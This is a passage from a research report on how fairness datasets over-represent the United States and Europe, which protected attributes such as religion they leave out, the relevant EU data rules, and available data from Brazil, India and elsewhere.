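2. The UK has about 67 million of the world's 7.84 billion people (the population figures for 2020), or 0.855%.
3. The ratio is 5.26/0.855 = 6.15.

The UK therefore appears about six times as often as its population would suggest. Some other countries, with population shares worked out from the published ratios:

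| Country | Papers | Share of the 228 | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 106 | 46.5% | 4.3% | 10.85 |
| Germany | 20 | 8.8% | 1.1% | 8.25 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 5.3% | 0.86% | 6.15 |
| India | 8 | 3.5% | 18% | 0.20 |
| Portugal | 7 | 3.1% | 0.13% | 23.38 |
| Iceland | 1 | 0.4% | 0.005% | 93.79 |

India would need about 40 of the 228 places to reach a ratio of 1. The ratio is much less useful for small countries. Iceland tops the list because of a single paper with 63 participants, so its rank is not evidence that fairness research focuses too much on Icelanders.

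Septiandri and colleagues also calculated the ratios by counting participants instead of papers. By this measure, the United States has 93.6% of all participants, and its ratio doubles to 21.85. Germany's ratio falls from 8.25 to 0.08, which changes it from over-represented to badly under-represented. This method counts a dataset's rows again each time a paper uses it. Thirteen papers used German Credit, so 13,000 of Germany's 15,750 participants are the same 1,000 borrowers counted 13 times. Colombia's ratio is 4.09 because it has 472,000 participants, but they come from at most four papers.

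For a fairness researcher, the number of papers is probably a better guide than the number of participants to how often anyone has checked a method on people from a country. The number of participants is more useful for judging how precise the results could be.

### Counts from 2024 to 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated this count for FAccT papers published after 2022, which leaves many papers uncounted. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected 942 papers from the FAccT proceedings up to July 2025, more than twice the 416 that Septiandri and colleagues started with. Researchers have made similar counts for neighbouring fields, though.

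Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *WEIRD ICWSM*, applied the method to a conference on social media research and found that only 37% of 420 papers were exclusively Western. Much of the apparent difference from less international fields comes from how the study treated 181 papers whose users' country was unknown. It assigned them the countries where each platform has users, so a paper on Twitter posts of unknown origin would count as covering dozens of countries. If all 181 landed in the "mixed" category, the other 239 papers include 157 exclusively Western ones, or 66%. *WEIRD ICWSM* also compares the 27% of its papers that use only American data with 93.6% at FAccT, but the FAccT figure is a share of participants. The comparable share of papers is 63%.

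*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 studies that tested online platforms such as Google Search and YouTube for bias and other problems. One hundred of them covered the United States and 24 covered Germany, the next most studied country. Brazil appeared in five, India in about as many, and most African countries in none. The review deliberately included only platforms that anyone with an internet connection can test, so a lack of published data from other countries is unlikely to explain this gap, though it could plausibly explain why fairness researchers use American tables.

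Many fairness papers name no place in their title or abstract. Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, recorded every country or region that appeared in the titles and abstracts of 1,570 papers. The United States came up 82 times, Europe 60, India seven, and Brazil and Africa three each. The mentions total 224, so at least 85% of the papers named no place. Some of these papers are theoretical, but a paper that introduces a debiasing method and tests it on COMPAS would normally be among them too, even though its evidence comes from one county in Florida.

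*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), the most recent count, covers researchers rather than data. Among 692 papers on AI bias, 48.7% had a first author based in the United States. In general fairness research, which supplies the definitions and methods that other areas use, the share was 58.3%. The papers come mainly from databases that favour English-language publications, so the true US shares may be lower.

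Researchers' locations are an imperfect guide to the people they study. In the platform audits, researchers based in Switzerland contributed to 15 studies, none of which covered Switzerland. Seven studies covered Russia, but none of them had a researcher based there.

### The countries in FairGround

The FairGround corpus allows a different kind of count, because it lists what is available rather than what researchers choose. Simson and colleagues (2025) published a table of the countries its datasets come from:

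| Country | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 28 | 59.6% |
| Portugal | 6 | 12.8% |
| Germany | 4 | 8.5% |
| Not applicable (synthetic data) | 3 | 6.4% |
| Netherlands, Slovenia, Taiwan, Turkey | 1 each | 2.1% each |
| Hungary, Switzerland and the United States together | 1 | 2.1% |
| World | 1 | 2.1% |

These entries add up to 47, but the corpus has 44 files. The list of files includes 25 from the United States instead of 28, and every other row matches. The table may describe an earlier version of the corpus with three more American files. The paper also reports that 23.4% of its datasets concern law, which fits a total of 47 (11/47) but not 44. With the corrected count, the American share is 25/44 = 57%, or 25/41 = 61% without the three synthetic files, which do not describe real people from any country.

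Merging all variants of the same data leaves 19 sources, with the following numbers of rows in the largest file of each:

| American sources | Rows | Other sources | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | 3,236,107 | Dutch census (Netherlands) | 60,420 |
| HMDA (mortgage applications) | 2,000,000 | Bank Marketing (Portugal) | 45,211 |
| Strategic Subject List | 398,684 | Credit card clients (Taiwan) | 30,000 |
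| Adult | 32,560 | Nursery applications (Slovenia) | 12,960 |
| Law School | 22,407 | Drug consumption (world) | 1,885 |
| MEPS (medical spending) | 17,570 | German Credit (Germany) | 1,000 |
| COMPAS | 11,757 | Student performance (Portugal) | 649 |
| Stop-and-frisk | 8,947 | Arrhythmia (Turkey) | 451 |
| Communities and Crime | 2,214 | Heart disease (three countries) | 303 |
| Ricci (promotion exams) | 118 | | |
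| Total | 5,730,364 | Total | 152,879 |

Ten of the 19 sources are American, or 53%. By rows, the American share is 5,730,364/5,883,243 = 97.4%.

### Why the shares range from 53% to 97%

Which of these shares matters depends on how someone uses the corpus. The share of files matters if they run a method on the whole corpus and average the results, because each file then has equal weight. American files would have 61% of the weight in that average.

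The share of sources is the best measure of how many independent places a researcher can test a method in. Folktables provides ten files, but they all come from one survey in one country, so a method that fails on all ten has failed in only one place. The weakness of this measure is that Ricci, which covers 118 people who took a promotion exam, counts as much as a survey of millions.

The share of rows matters to anyone pooling the data, since a single model trained on all 5.9 million rows would learn almost nothing from the rest of the world. It is also the least stable of the three measures. Folktables and HMDA alone have 89% of the rows. Without those two sources and the Strategic Subject List, the American share falls to 38% (95,573 of 248,452 rows). Rows also don't always represent people, since each row is a community in Communities and Crime and an application in HMDA.

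None of the three shares accounts for how often researchers use each dataset. Just over half of FairGround's sources are American, but 106 of the 128 papers in the FAccT count (83%) had American participants. The two figures cover different years and types of data, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that researchers could have used data from a more varied set of countries than they did.

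Better choices would not have helped them much, however, because FairGround has no dataset specific to Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The "World" entry has only 1,885 people, or about ten per country if they were spread evenly, so it does not fill this gap. When Simson and colleagues built a collection with no two datasets from the same country, they could include only ten, and they call the result insufficient. Only seven of the ten describe a single country, since the others are the synthetic, worldwide and three-country datasets.

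The FAccT papers cover images, text and interviews as well as tables, and they include some of the missing regions, with eight papers on India and some data from Colombia and Costa Rica. But neither count includes a standard tabular dataset of people from Lagos or Dhaka that a researcher could use to test a debiasing method.

### Do few countries lead to wrong conclusions?

The counts show that researchers have rarely tested fairness methods outside a few countries, but they don't show that the methods fail elsewhere. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their data does not directly establish that geographic concentration makes methods generalise worse, and the same is true of the counts of participants. Concluding that untested methods are probably wrong elsewhere requires some reason to think that results depend on place. Two such reasons are the differences between American states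 and the fact that the groups themselves change from country to country.

For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised communities in India. Interviewees described caste, a ranked social identity inherited at birth, as one of the main lines of discrimination. About 17% of Indians are Dalits, the most excluded group, and 8% are Adivasis, or indigenous people.

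The race column in Adult or Folktables has no categories for any of this. A bank in India that used the American categories would put almost every customer under "Asian". With only one group to compare, the demographic parity difference would be zero whatever the model predicted.

Religion raises a similar problem even though the categories have the same names across countries. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, points out that a minority religion in one country can be the majority religion in another, so finding that a model disadvantages Hindus where they are a minority is little evidence that it does so in India. Legal protections also vary by country. Wang notes that South Africa protects HIV status and New Zealand protects political opinion, while India protects caste but has no specific protection for age. Yet age is the only protected attribute that German Credit,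 Bank Marketing, Adult and COMPAS all record.

One reply is that a researcher can replace race with caste and run the same method, because the formulas for true positive rates still hold. Wang partly agrees, arguing that many measures may work for any group but that anyone who transfers a method needs to justify it. Such a transfer could go wrong in at least two places.

The first is proxies, which are ordinary columns that reveal a protected attribute. In many American cities, a postcode is a good guide to race because of past segregation. Sambasivan and colleagues explain that in India, slums and expensive houses often share a postcode, while a surname can reveal caste or religion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guessing a person's group from the postcode is right 90% of the time in one city and 55% in another, where half the people belong to each group. Deleting the postcode would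 remove much of a model's information about group in the first city and almost none in the second.

This probably affects debiasing methods as well. Simson and colleagues (2025) looked for the dataset characteristics that best predicted how much each of seven debiasing methods would change the gap in true positive rates. On average, the most important was how well the other columns predicted the protected attribute. Most of their data was American, so they could not test whether this holds for caste. If it does, which method works in a country would depend partly on the proxies there.

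The second is the standard of fairness. India's constitution provides for reservations, quotas for groups that have long faced discrimination. Suppose a college has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from a group with 15 reserved places. If the group fills exactly those places, 15% of its applicants get in, compared with 85 of the other 900 (9.4%). Under demographic parity, this 5.6-point gap would be a disparity to remove, although the college has only done what the quota requires. Nearly all of the 36 interviewees brought up reservations as an approach to algorithmic fairness.

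The interviews show how a method could fail but not how often it would. The clearest example of actual harm comes from 2020, when the pandemic cancelled the British A-level exams and an algorithm predicted students' grades, including those of students abroad. Lenders and Oloo describe a 2022 study of the effects in Bangladesh. The algorithm relied on mock exams, which are uncommon there, so schools set them up in a hurry. It also used each school's past results or, for schools with no record, international averages, which were lower than many Bangladeshi schools' actual results. Students in Bangladesh received worse predictions because the designers' assumptions came from British schools.

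This was a deployed algorithm, not a finding from a fairness paper. It shows that assumptions about data can fail in another country, but not that any published ranking of methods is wrong. As with COMPAS, the arithmetic applies across countries, but findings about which groups a model harms need new evidence in each one, and rankings of debiasing methods probably do too.

A dataset's count by country can improve while the same people within a country stay missing. Sambasivan and colleagues describe a face recognition service, used by police in eight Indian states, whose developers tried to reduce bias in a Western model by retraining it on photographs of Indian film stars, who are overwhelmingly light-skinned. Combining data from across India can also mislead a model. One interviewee pointed out that owning a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village, so a model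 could draw the wrong conclusion about one place from data on the other. Respondents also said that heads of households, usually men, often answered surveys on behalf of women, and that the data recorded the answers as the women's own.

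## Protected attributes that the data does not record

Even a dataset from the right country may have no column for a protected attribute such as religion. In 2024, Simson and colleagues measured how common this gap is by comparing the characteristics that anti-discrimination law protects with the contents of 36 tabular fairness datasets. Other laws cause part of the gap by restricting the collection of such data. The European Union relaxed one of these restrictions in July 2026.

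### What the law protects and what the tables contain

To avoid a purely American list of protected attributes, Simson and colleagues started with six human rights texts. These were the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the African and Arab charters, the declaration of ASEAN (an association of Southeast Asian states), the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They added US rules on lending and EU rules on hiring, partly because convenient summaries of both existed. The eight sources differ a good deal:

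| Attribute | Sources that name it | Sources that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 8 | |
| Sex or gender | 8 | |
| Religion | 8 | |
| Language | 6 | US lending, EU hiring |
| Property or wealth | 5 | American Declaration, US lending, EU hiring |
| Disability | 5 | Universal, African and American texts |
| Age | 4 | Universal, African, Arab and American texts |
| Sexual orientation | 3 | All except the EU Charter, US lending and EU hiring |

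The counts are only a rough guide to how well the law protects a group. Some lists are open-ended. The one in the Universal Declaration, for example, ends with "other status", which could cover age or disability. The researchers also left out some country-specific protections, such as veteran status.

They sorted the attributes into seven categories: gender and sexual identity, racial and ethnic origin, socioeconomic status, religion and opinion, family, disability and health, and age. For each category, they counted how many of the 36 datasets had a suitable column and how many experiments used one as the protected attribute. They could identify the protected attributes used in 233 experiments, sometimes by an educated guess.

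No dataset had a column for religion, belief or opinion. Three had a column for disability or health, but no experiment used those columns. Columns on socioeconomic status were more common, but researchers seldom used them. Legal protection is therefore a poor predictor of which attributes researchers study. All eight legal sources protect religion, while only four list age, which is in all of the most popular tables. A few experiments used attributes that none of the legal sources list, including alcohol consumption, body-mass index and profession, which suggests that some researchers choose from the columns they have.

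These figures cover research up to June 2021. Newer data covers disability somewhat better, because the American Community Survey asks about it and most of the Folktables tasks include the answer as a feature. Anyone could use that feature to compare a model's error rates for disabled and non-disabled people.

### Why the columns are missing

Data protection law is the most obvious cause. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The list, reproduced in Council of European Dentists (2026), includes religion, philosophical belief, political opinion, race, ethnic origin, union membership, health, genetics and sexual orientation, but not sex, age or wealth. The ban makes it harder for a European company to collect data on religion or health, even if it only wants to check whether its model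 discriminates.

The ban only partly explains why these attributes are missing. It covers race too, but race is one of the attributes fairness researchers study most, because their data is mostly American and the GDPR doesn't govern what the US Census Bureau asks. The two main European datasets also predate the 2016 regulation, although EU law already had a similar ban when the Portuguese bank made its calls.

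Official surveys lack data on religion mainly because governments decide not to ask about it. Simson and colleagues point out that many censuses have no such data, and that collection depends on political will. The surveys behind Adult and Folktables have no religion question either. Even laws that require companies to collect data to detect discrimination can leave religion out. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, the source of the HMDA mortgage data in FairGround, requires US lenders to report data on their applicants, but not their religion.

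The Americans with Disabilities Act strictly limits what US employers can ask about disability. The rule makes sense, since an employer who doesn't know about a disability can't deliberately reject someone for it. But hiring software can still disadvantage disabled people, for instance by giving lower scores to applicants with long gaps between jobs, and the employer would not be able to tell from its records.

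None of these rules explains why researchers neglect wealth, which many of their datasets describe. Simson and colleagues think part of the reason is its usual role in models. In Adult, income is the target, and in credit scoring, wealth is an ordinary feature. A target can't easily double as a protected attribute. If a model predicts who earns more than $50,000 and the groups are people above and below that line, the lower group has no high earners and therefore no true positive rate. Another reason is that people tend to see wealth as earned and changeable, so a model that favours richer applicants can seem to reward merit. The data is also flawed, since household surveys measure poverty coarsely and some developing countries have no data.

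Researchers may avoid disability because it covers very different conditions, some of which change over time, and a yes-or-no column can't capture them. Research on religion has concentrated on text. Several studies have found that language models associate Muslims with negative stereotypes, but Simson and colleagues found that fairness research had so far neglected decisions that deny Muslims loans or jobs. They also cite a count showing that recent papers at two fairness conferences mention race and gender about ten times as often as religion, disability, socioeconomic status or sexual orientation. This imbalance is part of the "vicious cycle" that their review warned about.

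### People whom the race column hides

Simson and colleagues argue that research on race does not make up for this neglect of religion, because a person can face both kinds of discrimination at once and race categories fail for some groups. Their example is people with roots in the Middle East or North Africa (MENA), whom US statistics have long counted as White. Research on race may still cover much of religion, since many congregations are racially homogeneous.

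The invented figures below show how this affects a fairness test. A lender's model decides on 1,000 applicants the data records as White.

| | Applicants | Approved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern or North African | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Other White applicants | 950 | 665 | 70% |
| All recorded as White | 1,000 | 685 | 68.5% |

A 30-point gap lowers the approval rate for the whole category by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. Anyone comparing White with Black applicants would see nothing unusual in that rate, and the file contains no data that would let them investigate further.

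The categories come from a directive from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets standards for federal statistics. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the first version, in 1977, had four races and a separate Hispanic category. A 1997 revision split Asians from Pacific Islanders and made self-identification the preferred way to collect the data. OMB (2024) then combined race and Hispanic origin in a single question that allows several answers, and made Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) a category separate from White. OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* lists seven minimum categories, including Hispanic or Latino. A survey that followed it would therefore also identify Hispanic people, which the race column of Folktables does not.

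OMB had evidence that the old questions worked badly. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* explains that Hispanic and MENA respondents regularly ticked "some other race". In an experiment alongside the 2010 census, more people answered a combined question than answered separate ones.

Little of the revision has reached the data so far. In November 2024 the U.S. Census Bureau (2024) planned to use the combined question in the American Community Survey and the 2030 census, but Talking Points Memo reports that it has dropped the plan. Other agencies still have to submit action plans for complying, and in March OMB (2026) postponed the deadline for these again, by a year, to March 28, 2027. The Congressional Research Service gives the final deadline as March 28, 2029, but DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race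 Categories Extended* gives it as September 28, 2029. The directive also doesn't require any agency to collect data on race. Some states have passed their own laws on counting MENA residents, but progress has been slow there too, as Alfaro (2026) reports from California in *Advocates urge El Cajon to support more accurate counting*.

NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports a proposal, published in September, to remove race and ethnicity from the 2030 census and ban a question on sexual orientation. The public could comment until October 14 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans*, 2026). The administration must send Congress its list of topics by April 1, 2027, and Congress has the final say. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the dispute was still growing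 in November.

Fairness researchers rarely use the census, but removing its race question would affect the surveys they do use. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, summarises the argument of Paul Starr, coeditor of *The American Prospect*, that most government and private surveys rely on the census as a benchmark. Without the question, the Census Bureau would have to estimate the group totals used to weight the American Community Survey from other records. Starr also warns about a proposal to end employers' reports on the race and sex of their staff, which cover about 50 million workers.

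The American Community Survey's separate ancestry question gives researchers a partial way to study MENA people in existing data, since they can pick out people who report Lebanese or Egyptian ancestry, for instance. The default Folktables tasks include only whether a person reported one ancestry or several. Adult and COMPAS do not allow anything comparable.

Researchers can also create such omissions themselves. Wang observes that fairness research generally reduces race to Black and White and gender to men and women, which leaves out multiracial and non-binary people. The two omissions need different solutions because multiracial people might reasonably join another category or form their own, depending on the question, whereas non-binary people by definition don't belong in either existing gender category.

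### Datasets that come from disabled people

Disability is nearly absent from standard tables, but researchers have collected a great deal of data from disabled people for other purposes. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines 190 datasets from 1984 to 2021 whose contributors were disabled or older people. They include voice recordings of people with speech impairments, videos of Deaf signers, text by people with dyslexia, and photographs by blind people. At least two of three annotators read each dataset's documentation and recorded what it disclosed about age, gender and race.

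Coverage of age was fairly good. Older adults were well represented overall, though not in datasets on autism, learning disabilities or developmental disabilities. Men and boys outnumbered women and girls overall, but the balance varied widely between communities. Women and girls were scarce in the autism datasets, which matches known gaps in diagnosis. Race was poorly covered, and the documentation often didn't explain who had assigned the labels. One dataset's spreadsheet had a "1" in the race column for every participant, with no key to explain what it meant.

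Such data can improve a speech recogniser or an app that describes photographs. It does little to supply the protected attributes missing from tabular datasets, because a blind person's photographs do not show how a bank treated their loan application. It is also hard to get. Anyone can download 84 of the 190 datasets and request another 41, but the creators of the remaining 65 (34%) did not offer to share them. Some caution about sharing is sensible, since disclosing a disability can expose people to discrimination.

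The paper also describes a case in which adding more examples did not fix a model's error. In a simulation by the researcher Jutta Treviranus, the models behind self-driving cars would run over a person who pushed themselves backwards in a wheelchair. After training on more images of wheelchair users, the models made the same mistake with greater confidence. Treviranus suspected that moving backwards was still an outlier in the new data. A yes-or-no disability column would have the same weakness, because a model can work well for disabled people on average and still fail those with unusual needs.

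### Guessing the missing attribute

Research on "fairness under unawareness" tries to measure and improve fairness without access to protected attributes, for example by guessing them from other information such as surnames. Even accurate guesses can produce badly wrong results if the group is small.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom belong to a religious minority. Its model approves 40% of the minority and 60% of everyone else. A method that infers religion from surnames correctly identifies 40 of the 50 and wrongly adds 40 other applicants.

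| | Applicants | Approved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, true membership | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Everyone else, true membership | 950 | 570 | 60% |
| Minority, as guessed | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Everyone else, as guessed | 920 | 550 | 59.8% |

The guesses about religion are right for 950 of the 1,000 people, but the measured gap in approval rates is 9.8 percentage points instead of 20. Half of the people guessed to be in the minority are not, and their higher approval rate hides much of the difference. Guessing may also be illegal in the EU, because the GDPR's ban covers data that reveals a person's religion as well as explicit records of it.

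Copying the attribute from another file can also introduce errors. Wang notes that these depend on the attribute, because age changes predictably, gender can change unpredictably, and race usually stays the same but depends on context. An old record is therefore enough to work out someone's current age, but it may give the wrong gender.

### What the EU AI Act requires of data

Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates the data behind systems the Act calls high-risk, which include those for hiring, education and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current wording. The rules bind providers, the companies that develop such systems or have them developed, but not a researcher who publishes a comparison of debiasing methods on the Adult dataset.

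German Credit shows how demanding the rules are. Suppose a lender in Spain wanted to train a credit-scoring system on it.

| What Article 10 asks for | What the lender would find |
|---|---|
| The origin of the data and the original purpose of collecting it | Loans by a bank in southern Germany, most likely Hypo Bank, between 1973 and 1975 |
| Assumptions about what the data measures | One column that mixes sex with marital status |
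| Data that is "sufficiently representative" of the people the system is for | Only borrowers whom a clerk had already approved, with bad credits oversampled |
| Attention to the geographical setting in which the system will operate | No customers of a Spanish bank |
| A check for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination | Possible for age, impossible for sex or religion |

Providers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The lender might still keep German Credit as a small part of a larger collection, because Article 10 allows several datasets to meet the standard together. The article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", so it doesn't settle how many people from a small group are enough.

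Checking for bias conflicts with the GDPR, since a lender needs to know its customers' religion to test for religious bias. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data, such as religion, to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, replaced that paragraph with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. It did so on the grounds that bias can also come from deployers, the organisations that use a system, and from systems outside the high-risk class, such as tools that score applications for public permits. Article 4a covers both but does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

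The conditions are strict. As the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, an organisation that uses the permission must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms and controls on who can see it
- keep the data from any other party
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
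- record why the processing was strictly necessary.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission proposed that the processing need only be "necessary", and the Council and Parliament raised the standard to "strictly necessary". The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for the stricter test in January. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still counts the rules on special categories among the safeguards that the amendment weakens or complicates. By contrast, the European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) stresses that biased AI can seriously harm disabled people and that a company can hardly detect such bias without data on disability.

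Companies may already use this permission, but most of the duties come later. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* shows that Article 4a belongs to a chapter that already applies. The amendment that added Article 4a also postponed Article 10, which was due to apply to credit scoring and hiring from August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists December 2, 2027 for these uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A lender may therefore test its credit model for religious bias now, but Article 10 does not yet require it to.

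The permission changes little for fairness research. The lender still has to obtain its customers' religion, and many may not want to disclose it to a bank. Even if they disclose it, the lender can't pass the data on to researchers and eventually has to delete it. An audit under Article 4a can therefore correct one company's model, but it doesn't produce a dataset that others could use. Researchers who want a shared dataset that records religion need a different GDPR exception, such as the one for scientific research or the one for explicit consent.

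## Tabular data from other countries that already exists

Many countries missing from fairness research have detailed records of their people. Their governments hold censuses, survey households and run national exams, and often release the individual records to researchers. The geographic gap therefore seems to come more from researchers not using raw records than from a shortage of them, but few of these records come in a form that a researcher can download, test a method on and share.

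Ding and colleagues noted that work on the Global South is central to other disciplines. Economists, for example, routinely use census and household survey data from these countries. *Educational Assortative Mating and Household Income Inequality* (2025) uses census samples from Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) uses household surveys from countries including Namibia, Tanzania, Pakistan and Sierra Leone, the last two downloaded from official websites in late 2025.

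### Official surveys that few fairness papers use

Fabris and colleagues documented several official datasets from outside the United States and Europe, including Colombian poverty data, a Costa Rican household survey, the Indian census and Indian student records.

The Colombian data comes from DANE, the national statistics agency, which runs its household survey every month. *Small Area Estimation of General Indicators in Off-Census Years* (2025) uses the September 2023 round to estimate poverty by department and self-reported ethnic group.

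Costa Rica's statistics institute, INEC, runs the Costa Rican survey, and Fabris and colleagues listed a link to it in 2022. The survey is easy to confuse with an Inter-American Development Bank file of 9,557 rows and 143 columns, which *Using Machine Learning to Predict Poverty Status in Costa Rican Households* (2021) describes. In a paper, the phrase "Costa Rican household data" alone could mean either one, the same problem as with German Credit.

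Surveys like these have an advantage over Adult because governments use them to make decisions. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes how. Many benefit applicants have no reliable proof of income, so an agency trains a model on a national survey that records both income and easily checked facts, such as education and household assets. The agency then collects only those facts from applicants and uses the model to estimate their income. In Latin America and elsewhere, such systems wrongly exclude more than 25% of the people they should reach. A fairness test on this data can therefore examine a prediction that affects people's lives, whereas few decisions depend on Adult's task of predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000.

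The surveys can be small, though. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) simulates a cash transfer programme with Ethiopia's 2015 living standards survey, which has complete data for 4,694 of its 4,954 households. A region with 2% of the country's households would account for only about 94 of those 4,694.

India's census office publishes its results mainly as tables about villages, towns and districts rather than people, but India does have large files on individual students. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2020) uses the 2009 scores of 384,977 candidates for the JEE, the national entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, a group of prestigious engineering schools. The scores became public through a Right to Information request. The file includes gender, postcode and birth category, the official classification that separates historically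 disadvantaged castes and tribes from the "general" category.

*Bias in Evaluation Processes* (2023) uses a copy of the JEE file that others had made available, and reports an average score of 35.1 for students in the general category and 18.2 for the others. It warns that the lower scores don't mean these students would do worse if admitted. The file has no information on how students did after admission, so it can't be used to check this.

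Researchers overlook such data partly because of how they look for datasets. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) includes only datasets that at least three fairness papers had used and that were available from a known repository, such as UCI. Eight of the 15 entries in its overview are American, and none is from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The rule makes sense for a survey of common practice, but researchers who choose from the list won't find datasets that no fairness paper has used.

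### Brazil's national school exam

ENEM (Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio) is the exam Brazilians take at the end of secondary school, and public universities use its scores for admission. Inep, an agency linked to the education ministry, publishes the results with one row per candidate. In *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022) proposed the 2020 edition as a fairness benchmark. They needed a large dataset with more than two possible outcomes and wanted to move away from the field's overused tables.

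The file has about 5.78 million rows. It records each candidate's race, sex, age range and marital status, the type and location of their school, answers to 25 questions about their household, and scores in four subject areas and an essay. Alghamdi and colleagues predicted the humanities score, divided into two or five classes, and used race as the protected attribute.

Their cleaning removed about three quarters of the rows, compared with 7.4% for Adult, and left about 1.4 million. They dropped rows with missing values, repeat candidates, and people who took the exam for practice before their final year. Many of the missing values probably belong to people who registered but did not turn up, since the exam took place in January 2021, during the pandemic. If poorer candidates stayed away more often, the cleaned table under-represents them.

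Alghamdi and colleagues used ENEM to test FairProjection, a post-processing method. A trained model gives each student a probability for each class, and FairProjection multiplies these probabilities by correction factors. It chooses factors that change the output as little as possible while keeping differences between groups within a set limit.

They compared FairProjection with five other methods on ENEM, Adult, COMPAS and HSLS, a survey of American high school students. They measured unfairness by the average odds difference between two groups.

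- FairProjection and ExpGrad, which Ding and colleagues had also tested, did best overall and were the most consistent across the four datasets.
- On ENEM and HSLS, a method that forces equalized odds came closest to equal error rates but lost four points of accuracy. Four of the others came reasonably close for less than one point.
- The reject-option method, which flips predictions close to the cut-off, did well on ENEM and HSLS but poorly on COMPAS. On Adult its results were too inconsistent to plot.

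A study that used only Adult and COMPAS would have dismissed the reject-option method. The method did well on school data from both Brazil (ENEM) and the United States (HSLS), so its success on ENEM isn't evidence of a difference between the countries. The subject of the data probably mattered more. Isolating the effect of the country would require the same kind of data from both places, and ENEM and HSLS come closer to that than ENEM and Adult.

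These comparisons used a sample of 50,000 candidates. The full table was useful mainly for measuring speed. ExpGrad took 224 minutes on it, and FairProjection took less than 12.

Other researchers have since used ENEM. *FRAPPE* (2023) tests a debiasing method on it alongside Adult, COMPAS and HSLS. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses 10,000 candidates from the state of São Paulo and predicts whether their languages score is above 575.

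Papers already use different versions of ENEM, some of which merge Indigenous candidates with other groups or drop them. In their two-group experiments, Alghamdi and colleagues put White and Asian candidates in one group and everyone else in the other, which combines Indigenous candidates with the much larger Black and brown groups. The 2026 paper keeps only White candidates (62%) and Black or brown candidates (38%), leaving out Indigenous and Asian candidates. Brazil's own categories would support a separate result for each group, as Alghamdi and colleagues showed by also running experiments with all five.

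### Privacy law and the ENEM files

In 2022, the ENEM data had a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy the files but not distribute altered versions. Alghamdi and colleagues therefore published their cleaning code and a link to the official site instead of hosting the data. If the government removes a file or changes its format, the code stops working.

CGU (2022), the Brazilian government's audit office, reported that Inep was restructuring its files to prevent anyone from identifying people in them, as the country's data protection law requires. Since the 2020 edition, the files have left out the code of the candidate's school and the municipalities where candidates were born and live. Without the school code, nobody can use the files to check whether a gap between racial groups also exists among students of the same school. Researchers can apply to Inep to use more detailed data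 under controlled conditions.

The 2023 edition is openly available. CMRI (2025), a government commission that decides appeals over information requests, confirmed that Inep had updated its files in July 2024. The 2024 edition may be much less useful. According to thaismdr (2026), in *[Data] br_inep_enem*, a request to update the copy kept by the open-data project Base dos Dados, Inep now publishes separate tables for participants, results and exam questions because of the privacy law. If users can't link the tables, they can't tell which scores belong to Black candidates. Researchers then couldn't calculate any of the fairness metrics in this report and would have to keep using older editions.

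### Census records from 104 countries

IPUMS International distributes census and survey microdata from the United States and other countries. IPUMS's *Harmonized International Census Data For Social Science and Health Research* lists 104 countries, 656 censuses and surveys, and over a billion person records. National statistical offices supply the data, and registered researchers can use it for free.

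The collection includes many of the places missing from fairness research. The table combines the IPUMS list from March 2024 with the additions in IPUMS's *Introducing*, a page of news about the collection:

| Country | Samples | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 3 censuses | 1991 to 2011 |
| Brazil | 6 censuses | 1960 to 2010 |
| India | 6 national sample surveys | 1983 to 2009 |
| Kenya | 6 censuses | 1969 to 2019 |
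| Nigeria | 5 household surveys | 2006 to 2010 |
| Pakistan | 3 censuses | 1973 to 1998 |
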